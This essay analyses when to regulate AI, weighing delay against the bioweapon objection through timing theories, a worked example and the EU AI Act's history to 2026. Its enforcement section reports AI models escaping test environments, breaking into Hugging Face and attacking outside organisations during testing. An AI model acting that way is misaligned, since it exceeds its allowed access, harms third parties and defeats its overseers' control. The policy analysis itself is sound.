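# Whether to delay AI regulation when superintelligence is expected within twenty years, and the bioweapon objection

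## The question and the ideas it depends on

The debate over when to regulate AI is about whether governments should write binding rules for the most capable systems now or wait until they know more about the technology and its dangers. People who expect enormous change soon often want rules soon, but some who expect AI to overtake human beings within two decades still oppose most of the proposed rules. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst and the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that superintelligence was 80 to 90 percent likely within twenty years. In the same conversation he called catastrophic misuse of AI "a real threat model, obviously", but he still thought big regulatory steps were premature.

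Advocates of delay argue that nobody yet knows what superintelligent systems will look like, who will control them or which of their dangers will matter most, so anyone writing rules today has to guess. Mistaken rules tend to last because companies, agencies and courts build around them, which makes them hard to undo. Social scientists call this path dependency. On this view, waiting lets a government write better rules and reduces the risk of locking in the outcome it feared.

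The main objection to delaying regulation concerns biological weapons. Scientists have long understood what an attack requires, and researchers can test how much present models help with it. A rule against that danger would therefore fit its target whatever superintelligence turns out to look like. If the rule comes too late, a pandemic may result.

### Superintelligence and timelines

Superintelligence means an AI system better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. "Nearly all" excludes programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but cannot plan a budget. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower standard. RAND, an American policy research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations define it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work (RAND, 2025). Most published forecasts concern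 AGI or something close to it, so they bear on superintelligence only indirectly.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. RAND puts the plausible window for AGI between 2030 and 2040, possibly earlier, with substantial uncertainty. Surveys of AI researchers have given later dates, but these estimates change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers surveyed in 2022 gave 2060 as the median year by which "high-level machine intelligence" would be as likely as not. A similar survey a year later gave 2047, thirteen years sooner.

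Researchers who are optimistic about their field may be over-represented in such surveys, and rewording a question can substantially change the date they give. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81 percent, and another quarter gave 30 percent.

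It is no longer eccentric to expect superintelligence within twenty years, though opinion is far from unanimous. Someone can be 90 percent sure that it will arrive by 2045 and still have no idea about details that a law would have to deal with, such as whether three companies or three thousand will own it, and whether it will run in a few guarded data centres or on everybody's laptop.

### Frontier models, compute thresholds and open weights

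A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This year's frontier models will be ordinary in a few years, so a legislature that wants to regulate frontier models needs some test for which models count.

The usual test is a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations, which California used in SB 53, its 2025 disclosure law. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to reach that number, so companies train such models on many thousands of chips at once. The test appeals to lawmakers because a developer can count the operations and can usually tell before training begins whether a model will exceed the threshold, without anyone having to judge how capable or dangerous the model is.

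But computation is only a proxy for ability, and how well it tracks ability changes over time. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that the computing power used to train AI grew by an average factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, the biggest models would cross a threshold set at a hundred times the largest existing model in about three years, and much more ordinary models would cross it some years later. A threshold can also miss some of the most capable models. Developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, point out that a threshold based on training does not count this computation. Some critics, including Ball, would rather select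 which companies to regulate by their size or research spending (entity-based regulation).

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. This lets researchers and small firms study and adapt systems they could never afford to build. Some defenders of open weights also value them as a check on the power of a few large companies. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do next. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

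Open weights complicate the path-dependency argument for delaying regulation. Laws are hard to undo, as advocates of delay stress, but a legislature can at least amend them, while nobody can recall every copy of a model once copies have spread. Regulators who wait to see whether a model is dangerous may find out too late for a rule on its release to work.

### What counts as regulation

People who argue for or against "AI regulation" often mean different things by it. The term covers at least five kinds of measure, which differ greatly in how much they require of the lawmakers who write them.

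| Measure | What it demands | When it applies | What lawmakers need to know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The company publishes how it looks for dangers and what it finds | Before any harm | Roughly which companies matter |
| Liability | The company pays for harm that a court holds it responsible for | After harm | Very little, since courts judge the facts as they arise |
| Testing before release | The company checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it | Before release | Which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them |
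| Licensing | Nobody trains or sells certain models without permission | Before training or sale | What an applicant should have to prove |
| Ban or pause | Nobody builds certain systems, permanently or for a time | Before development | That the danger outweighs what people lose by stopping |

Every measure here except liability is an advance rule, meaning a legal duty that applies before any harm has happened. Liability appeals to advocates of delay because it applies only after harm and so requires no forecast. But someone has to trace the harm to its cause. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build products on it and the people who use them. The damage from a biological attack could also exceed what any company is able to pay, and a verdict could not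 compensate the people killed.

Some developers already test their models before release without a legal duty to do so. In 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The open questions are whether the law should require such testing, and whether a bad result should block a release or only require the company to report it.

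Bans also vary in strictness. *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, considered a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, which would last until scientists agree that development can proceed safely and under control and the public strongly supports it. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the ban and Ball argued against it. Most laws require the state to show that a product is dangerous, but this ban would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to persuade scientists and the public that superintelligence is safe.

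A person can support some of these measures and oppose others. According to Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported the narrower SB 53 a year later. Someone can also, without contradiction, want disclosure now and compulsory testing once the tests are good enough, but never want licensing. Asking whether someone is "for regulation" therefore reveals little about their views unless one also asks which measure, against which danger, and when.

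### What a biological attack requires

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacity. To carry out an attack, someone must generally intend it, have the relevant knowledge, get the materials and equipment, have enough laboratory skill to make the work succeed, and then release the result. Failure at any point can stop the attempt.

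Of these requirements, AI helps most with knowledge, since a general-purpose model can gather scattered information and explain it to a beginner faster than a search engine would. It helps to some extent with laboratory skill, because models can help people work out why a procedure went wrong, which used to take an experienced colleague. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think novices still face serious barriers in acquiring equipment, obtaining controlled materials and carrying out complicated procedures by hand. An update from the same project, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), also found that AI helps more at some stages of weapons development than at others, and called the evidence limited and contested.

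Simple arithmetic shows why the distribution matters. Suppose a would-be attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past each obstacle. If lack of knowledge would have stopped half of such people, a model that removes that obstacle doubles the overall chance of success. If nine in ten could have found the knowledge anyway, the same model raises the overall chance by only a ninth. If hardly anyone gets through the laboratory work, the overall chance stays small in both cases, though even a small chance may be alarming if more people try. These figures are invented, and real obstacles are not independent, since good advice can also improve someone's laboratory work. Still, many disagreements about AI and bioweapons stem from different views about which obstacle limits attackers most.

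The same list shows that acting early against bioweapons need not mean regulating AI early. In synthesis screening, for example, sellers of made-to-order DNA check who is ordering and whether the sequence is dangerous. This screening targets the supply of materials and would be useful even if chatbots had never existed. An opponent of rules for AI models can consistently support it, so anyone raising the bioweapon objection has to show both that the danger is real and that rules on the models themselves would add something.

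### Uplift and the comparison group

Researchers usually measure AI's contribution by uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In an uplift study, they give one group a model and another group an alternative, usually the internet without AI, and compare their performance. Having participants do the real task would be illegal and unethical, so researchers often substitute harmless laboratory work that requires similar abilities.

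The result depends heavily on what the comparison group gets. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 percent of volunteers complete an exercise with no help, 30 percent with a search engine and 40 percent with a new AI model. The model's uplift is 30 points against no help and 10 points against search. Now suppose that 38 percent complete it with an open-weight model that anyone can already download. Withholding the new model would then lower the completion rate by 2 points. Bengio and colleagues call this last quantity marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They also warn about relying on it, because each release in a series can look acceptable compared with the one before while the total risk increases greatly.

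The figure also depends on whether researchers report a difference or a ratio, and on whom they recruit. A rise from 1 percent to 3 percent is an increase of two percentage points and also a tripling. Undergraduates with no laboratory experience may gain a lot from a model and still fail, while trained biologists may gain little and succeed. Experts still disagree about which kind of person AI mainly helps. Studies of uplift between 2023 and 2026 had mixed results, partly because they differed in these choices and partly because the models kept improving.

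### Deep uncertainty

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: a model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into the model, and how to value the possible outcomes. Insurers, by contrast, do not know which houses will burn down, but they know roughly how many will, and they agree on how fires start.

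An error in a forecast's model does more damage than an error in one of its numbers. The forecasters who planned the Channel Tunnel between England and France mostly left out competition from budget airlines and price cuts by ferry companies. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted, and more careful estimates of the factors they did include would not have corrected the forecast. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues more generally that, under such conditions, policy advice built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

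Much of AI's future fits the description. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically as AI takes over AI research. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Deep uncertainty does not settle whether to delay regulation. Supporters of delay often appeal to it, but Kolt and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that by the time anyone properly understands what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively, so the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. They compare this to closing borders in an epidemic, which does the most good at the start, when officials know least. They want governments to be able to act early, under rules designed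 to be revised. The strength of their argument depends on whether legislatures actually revise their rules, which believers in path dependency doubt.

People who raise the bioweapon objection avoid part of this dispute by arguing that uncertainty about bioweapons is of the shallower kind, since people broadly agree on what an attack requires and experiments can quantify some of the steps. A sceptic can accept both points and still hesitate, because a study of volunteers doing harmless laboratory work can show whether a model makes them better at it, but not how many people in the world want to start an epidemic or how many of those would have given up without the help.

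## Before the AI debate: theories of when to regulate a new technology

### Collingridge's dilemma

Before AI, governments had to decide how early to regulate cars and nuclear reactors. The best-known account of why this is hard is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) and complain that researchers cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

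Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only once companies have built products, sold them widely and made them part of social and economic life. Those same steps make the technology hard to change, so people mostly discover its effects by coming to depend on it. In one of Collingridge's examples, electricity planners feared a shortage more than a surplus, so they assumed demand would grow strongly and built large power stations to match. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand grew, and the forecast looked correct. Local generation and energy saving looked like riskier investments.

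Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply, rather than try to forecast better. This meant keeping several technical options alive, avoiding large fixed costs, and choosing many small units over a few huge ones. He treated long lead times, big units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Both sides of a dispute about when to regulate can quote him, because an entrenched industry and an entrenched law are both hard to correct.

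The dilemma does not apply equally to every danger. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time is that people understand a technology poorly at first and come to depend on it only later. But people may understand a particular danger before the technology spreads, in which case the first half of the dilemma does not hold. A technology may also spread so fast that people depend on it while they still understand it poorly.

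### Option value

Economists had worked on part of this problem a few years earlier. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined an authority that must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing what each choice is worth. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) explains that it is worth paying something to wait for the missing information, because the authority can still log a preserved forest later but cannot restore a felled one.

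Suppose, for illustration, that logging would bring in 60, and that the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or 10, with equal chances. The forest is worth 55 on average, so logging looks better on a simple comparison. But if the authority waits until it knows the forest's value, it can keep the forest in the good case and sell the timber in the bad one, for an average of 80. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than logging now, minus the cost of the delay. Economists call this gain option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

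Fisher later stated the conditions more generally. A reversible choice deserves this extra credit when costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. The argument therefore does not apply to a government that would learn nothing by waiting.

The redwood example can support either delaying a law or acting early, depending on whether cutting down the tree is compared to passing the law or to the harm the law would prevent. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) develops the argument for delay. It treats passing a law as an investment, because lawmakers cannot recover what they spent on a law that turns out to be useless, are often unsure of its benefits, and can usually postpone it. The American judge Richard Posner used the same theory to argue for early action on climate change, saying that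 modest cuts in emissions now would buy the option of slowing or stopping warming more cheaply later.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) puts both kinds of irreversibility into one model. A policy against pollution commits firms to costs they cannot recover, such as filters for power stations, while the pollution itself may last for a very long time. In one numerical example, a government should act once 6.74 million tons of a pollutant have built up if it never decays, but can wait until 13.05 million tons if 2 percent disappears each year. Permanent damage therefore justifies acting much sooner. Greater uncertainty is a reason to wait longer, since the two thresholds rise to 16.21 and 25.75 million tons when the random swings in the amount of pollutant are four times as large.

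Uncertainty favours delay in this model because adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while a short wait adds only a short period's emissions. That is reasonable for smoke, but less so for an epidemic, which could do most of its damage during the wait. Pindyck also concedes that it may be extreme to assume that none of a policy's costs can be recovered. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, adds that political inflexibility also makes policies hard to reverse, and notes that the irreversibility of policy often has a larger effect than that of environmental damage. Whether the theory favours early laws depends, as Sunstein says of climate policy, on how likely and how large the losses are on every side.

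### The precautionary principle and its critics

Many governments have adopted the precautionary principle for such cases. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Some versions of the principle also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as the conditional ban on superintelligence that Tegmark defended would do.

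Chesterman (2023) summarises the usual criticisms of the precautionary principle in *From Ethics to Law*. The weak version is close to a truism, because hardly anyone demands certainty before taking precautions. The strong version defeats itself, because precautions can also do harm. Sunstein makes the second criticism in an earlier essay, which argues at length that every option carries risks, so a government that tried to be cautious about everything would have to forbid every step, "including no step at all". For example, a country that burns less coal may build more nuclear reactors, which carry irreversible dangers too.

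Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that the risks on the two sides are often very unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American group that supports stronger regulation, gives the example of offshore oil. If saving energy makes some wells unnecessary, drilling them risks a possible catastrophe, while leaving them undrilled carries no appreciable risk. This is a fair answer to the claim that precaution always paralyses, but it only works where someone can compare the risks, and the principle was meant for cases where that is difficult. Some of the disagreement is about what the principle is. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) notes that people can treat it as a condition on how governments choose policies or as a rule about what to believe, and an objection to one reading may not apply to the other.

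Chesterman thinks people invoke the precautionary principle too freely in discussions of AI. An ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is enough for self-driving cars, because even if nobody knows exactly how often they will crash, everyone understands what a crash is and can compare crashes with the record of human drivers. He reserves the principle for dangers whose nature and probability are both uncertain, such as a general AI that turns on its makers. By that test, the bioweapon objection is hardly an appeal to precaution, since it concerns a danger that people already understand.

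### The timing of laws

In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), Gersen and the law professor Eric Posner focus more on the legislature than on the danger being regulated. They argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the costs and benefits arrive and therefore which citizens, companies and officials gain. Constitutions and legislatures already restrict when laws can pass or take effect. Gersen and Posner think such restrictions can hold back legislators who serve themselves at the public's expense, and can correct faults in how legislatures deliberate. For instance, a compulsory pause before a final vote gives a panic time to subside. It also gives an industry more time to profit under the old rules, so a decision to wait favors some groups over others.

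People also react to laws before they take effect. In *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, Fagan and Khan model a government that expects a crisis at some unknown time and must choose when a preventive measure will start, while citizens decide how much to prepare. If the government announces that it will soon build a sea wall, people may settle and invest in the area behind it, which makes the wall more valuable. If the start date is far off, they expect the flood to come first and do not invest. The best date is therefore earlier than it would be if nobody reacted. But a government that builds too early may put the wall in the wrong place or build one that was not needed.

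### A worked example

The following calculation combines these ideas, using invented numbers for illustration. A government faces a danger that will eventually cause a loss of L = 100 unless a suitable rule is in force. A rule costs K = 10. If the government regulates now, there is a probability p that the rule fits the danger and averts the whole loss. If the rule does not fit, it averts nothing, and path dependency adds a lock-in cost of M = 20. The government can instead wait until it knows the right rule, but there is a probability q that the harm comes first.

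Compared with never doing anything, the two choices are worth:

- Acting now: pL − K − (1 − p)M
- Waiting: (1 − q)(L − K)

With p = 0.4, acting now is worth 40 − 10 − 12 = 18. Waiting is worth 90 × (1 − q), which is more than 18 if q is below 0.80. A government that will probably write the wrong rule should therefore wait even if the harm is more likely than not to come first. With p = 0.9, acting now is worth 90 − 10 − 2 = 78, and waiting is better only if q is below about 0.13. Two people who agree about the size of the danger and how soon it might arrive could still disagree about when to regulate, because one is more confident that the government will write the right rule.

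So far we have assumed that a rule that doesn't fit the technology stays in place permanently. Now let r be the probability that the legislature repairs it once the right rule is known. This adds (1 − p)r(1 − q)(L − K) to the value of acting now. With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, it adds 4.05, which raises the value of acting now to 82.05. Waiting is worth 81, so the chance of repair is just enough to make acting now the better choice. With p = 0.4 and the same q and r, the value of acting now rises to 42.3, still far below 81.

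The table gives the value of q above which acting now is the better choice.

| Chance that the rule fits | No repair (r = 0) | Even chance of repair (r = 0.5) | Certain repair (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Being able to correct a rule later strengthens the case for acting early, but it does not justify passing a rule that is a poor guess. Even if the legislature were certain to correct its mistakes, a rule with p = 0.4 would be worth passing now only if the harm had at least an even chance of coming first.

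The example overstates the value of waiting in one respect, because it assumes that a government that waits always finds the right rule. Suppose instead that waiting raises the chance of a good fit only from 0.9 to 0.95. With q = 0.1, waiting is then worth 0.9 × (95 − 10 − 1) = 75.6, less than the 78 from acting now with no chance of repair. The government might also wait and then fail to pass any rule.

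The example also leaves out learning that happens only because a rule exists, which Parisi and colleagues include in an extension of their model. For instance, a duty to report accidents can reveal facts that nobody would have collected while regulators waited. This favours early rules that produce information.

Other omissions count against acting early. A bad rule can make things worse, for example by driving research to places with weaker oversight. Chesterman notes that when the United States restricted stem cell research in 2001, one of the main results was that American researchers fell behind those in other countries.

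Putting L and M on a single scale also involves a moral assumption. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it differs in kind from a loss of money, so no sum would express it. Many people would say the same about deaths in a disaster. Anyone who accepts this can still use the calculation to see in which direction each factor changes the result, but should not expect it to settle the question.

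### Rules that lasted too long, and a delay that did damage

Past laws offer some evidence of how hard laws are to repair. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky", partly because a new law creates a compliance industry with its own reasons to keep it. Their example is California's flammability rule for furniture. Because California is such a large market, the rule became in effect a national standard, and it left flame-retardant chemicals, some of them possibly toxic, in furniture across the country. People understood the harm to health only later. The rule dated from 1975, and it took California until 2013 to replace its test with one that manufacturers could pass without the chemicals.

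The official limit on lead exposure erred in the other direction, by being too lenient. In the 1930s the scientist Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine the limit. Few scientists challenged his view before the 1960s. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge worried about this pattern, in which a few experts dominate a field and nobody is well placed to notice their bias. The lead limit harmed the public because an official limit that is too lenient reassures people and weakens the demand for a better one.

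The motor car shows how delay can make a technology harder to regulate. Chesterman recounts that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of cars in 1906 and thought the chief one was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that comes from energy use, and attempts to cut these emissions meet economic and political resistance. Governments let cities and industries grow around the petrol engine for decades, which made changing course steadily more expensive. A law written in 1906 would not have helped much, because it would have dealt with dust. The harmful delay came later, after scientists had begun to understand the problem of carbon emissions.

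These stories show that each kind of mistake happens, but not how often. Dickinson and Frazier believe that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, but they offer only examples. Counting the cases would be hard, since early laws that work well attract little comment.

People also disagree about which laws belong on the list of failures. Dickinson and Frazier include the environmental impact statements that American agencies must prepare before major projects. Each statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million, and nobody has measured the benefits well. Sunstein accepts that the statements can be burdensome but defends them for their option value, because they make officials consider the damage before doing something they cannot undo.

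### Laws that expire and laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a law with a sunset clause instead of choosing between a permanent law now and no law at all. The clause makes the law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's supporters have to show that it works. In the worked example, this raises r because the legislature has to look at the law again.

But a sunset clause can also end a good law, because opponents who could never have repealed it may be able to block its renewal. With p = 0.9, a one-in-ten chance that a fitting rule lapses before the harm arrives subtracts 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 from the value of acting now, more than twice the 4.05 that an even chance of repair added. With p = 0.4, the same risk subtracts only 4, while the chance of repair adds 24.3. Sunset clauses are therefore better suited to rules that legislators seriously doubt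 than to rules they have good reason to trust.

Dickinson and Frazier recommend two other devices. A sunrise clause delays the start of a law until certain conditions hold, such as an agency having enough experts to judge companies' reports. A retrospective review requires someone to check later whether the law reduced the harm it was meant to address. They add that the law has to specify who will do the review, what they will measure and which findings would lead to repeal, or the review may become a formality.

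Trigger laws go further by setting different duties for different futures. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislatures pass laws now that take effect only when specified events happen. If AI destroyed many jobs, extra unemployment benefits would begin automatically, and if employment grew, workers would get better sick leave instead. Other duties could increase as models became more powerful. Skladany expects such laws to make politicians think through several futures and to let companies know in advance what will be required of them. Some AI companies have already made voluntary "if-then" commitments to add a particular safeguard once a model has a particular ability. Skladany considers these insufficient because they do not cover every company, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe enough.

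Triggers reduce the foresight a legislature needs, but the legislature still has to choose today what to measure. A compute threshold is one imperfect trigger. Job losses are a fairly forgiving trigger because they build up over months, which leaves time to respond. A law meant to prevent a sudden disaster needs a trigger that comes before the disaster, so somebody has to know the warning signs in advance.

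Lawmakers can also act sooner by writing less precise laws. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats vagueness as a form of flexibility and concludes that the less precise a law is, the less reason there is to delay it. For example, a duty to take reasonable care can still apply after changes in technology that would make a fixed list of tests obsolete. But a less precise law gives companies less guidance and leaves judges to decide more of what it means.

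Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will write many adaptive laws, because voters reward visible action and revising a law can look like backing down. They would rather have courts apply existing liability principles and legislators pass temporary statutes to fill real gaps. Chesterman is warier of relying on courts, because they can rule only on cases brought to them. He does not consider waiting a strategy, but thinks it may give a government time to develop one. He thinks waiting can be useful if the government uses that time to watch the technology and work with the people who build it.

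## 2021 to 2026: Europe's early law and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act is the main real-world test of legislating early. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators have since reworked it twice, once before it passed and once just before its largest set of duties was due to start.

### A draft about uses of AI

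The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. These included software used to rank job applicants, mark exams or assess who should get credit, and AI used as a safety part in products such as lifts. Their makers would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and let people oversee the results. Makers of chatbots would only have to ensure users were told they were dealing with a machine, and most other software would face no new duties.

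This made sense when each system did one job. A regulator can ask whether a program for sorting CVs treats women fairly, because somebody built it to sort CVs. ChatGPT could sort CVs, write code and explain chemistry, and OpenAI could not know which of these a given customer would want. The draft placed most of the obligations on whoever put a model to a high-risk use and very few on the company that trained it, although that company was best placed to test and change the model.

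National governments had started to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but their joint text of December 2022 left the details for the Commission to decide later. The European Parliament added duties for the models themselves in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties that autumn and asked for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

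Under the final text, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's later threshold. When EU negotiators chose their threshold, GPT-4 was probably one of very few models above it.

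The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools, and not only its training compute, can place it in this group. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also raise an alert about a model, which may lead the Commission to designate it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The legislators had therefore partly foreseen the complaint that training compute is a poor guide to danger.

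### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Legislators left that to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or by another method that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, accepts. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

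Signatories have to examine four dangers in every systemic-risk model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For weapons, they have to ask whether the model makes an attack by malicious people significantly easier or significantly more damaging, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The code suggests methods such as question sets, deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous answers, and uplift studies.

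Each company must also define levels of risk in advance and say which it would accept. If a model's risk exceeds the acceptable level, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. The code does not set that level, so Skladany's complaint that voluntary "if-then" commitments let each company decide what is safe enough still partly applies. But a European company, or an American one selling in Europe, now has to defend its decision to a regulator.

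### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties, the core of the 2021 draft, were due to start on 2 August 2026. They depended on technical standards to show manufacturers what requirements such as adequate accuracy mean in practice, and on national authorities to check the results, but both were late. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

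| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images made without consent, and for child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

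In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national bodies, which had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". They also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk. Still, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it a mistake to read the amendment as a broad pause, and the table supports this.

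The Omnibus is evidence about r, the chance of repair in the worked example. Europe repaired the law in about eight months, but mostly by changing dates. Nobody will know how well the high-risk duties work until they apply, more than six and a half years after the first draft. The postponement also favored companies that bet on it over those that prepared on time for August 2026 and so spent money sixteen months early, and both will remember this when the next deadline approaches.

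### New powers and the first cases

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models during the first year that their duties applied. The law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the Union or have it recalled.

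On paper, these powers are extensive. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for every kind of access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs of the inspectors' activity. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This may be the most useful power against a danger like a pandemic, since a fine would come too late.

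The unit that evaluates models has a small staff for the job. It had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests, and Google described a similar incident in September. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

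On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission answered that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. The Commission replies that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. Bloomberg's sources suggested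 reconciling the two positions by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

This gap probably matters less for biological weapons than for agents that escape. A stranger who wants help with a pathogen usually has to wait until the developer releases the model, and by then the Act clearly applies. The exceptions are someone who steals the weights and an employee with bad intentions.

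### A moving target

Critics of the Act say that lawmakers kept writing rules for technology that was about to change. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, compares them to the British officers who fortified Singapore against an attack from the sea, only for the Japanese army to arrive overland from the north. On Leicht's account, the rules became outdated twice. Lawmakers first regulated systems built for particular jobs, and then general-purpose models arrived. They added a compute threshold and duties that apply before release, but developers then began to rely more on computation at the answering stage, which such a threshold misses, and to release models in frequent small steps, so that "before release" no longer meant one clear moment. The code of practice had to address these gaps.

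Leicht doubts that closer monitoring would help. Investment in chips reveals little about the next kind of AI, because the same chips can run almost any design, and outsiders sometimes learn of a research advance only after a company has built it into a product. Job losses and actual harm are easier to see, but they may appear too late to guide a law if AI abilities jump suddenly.

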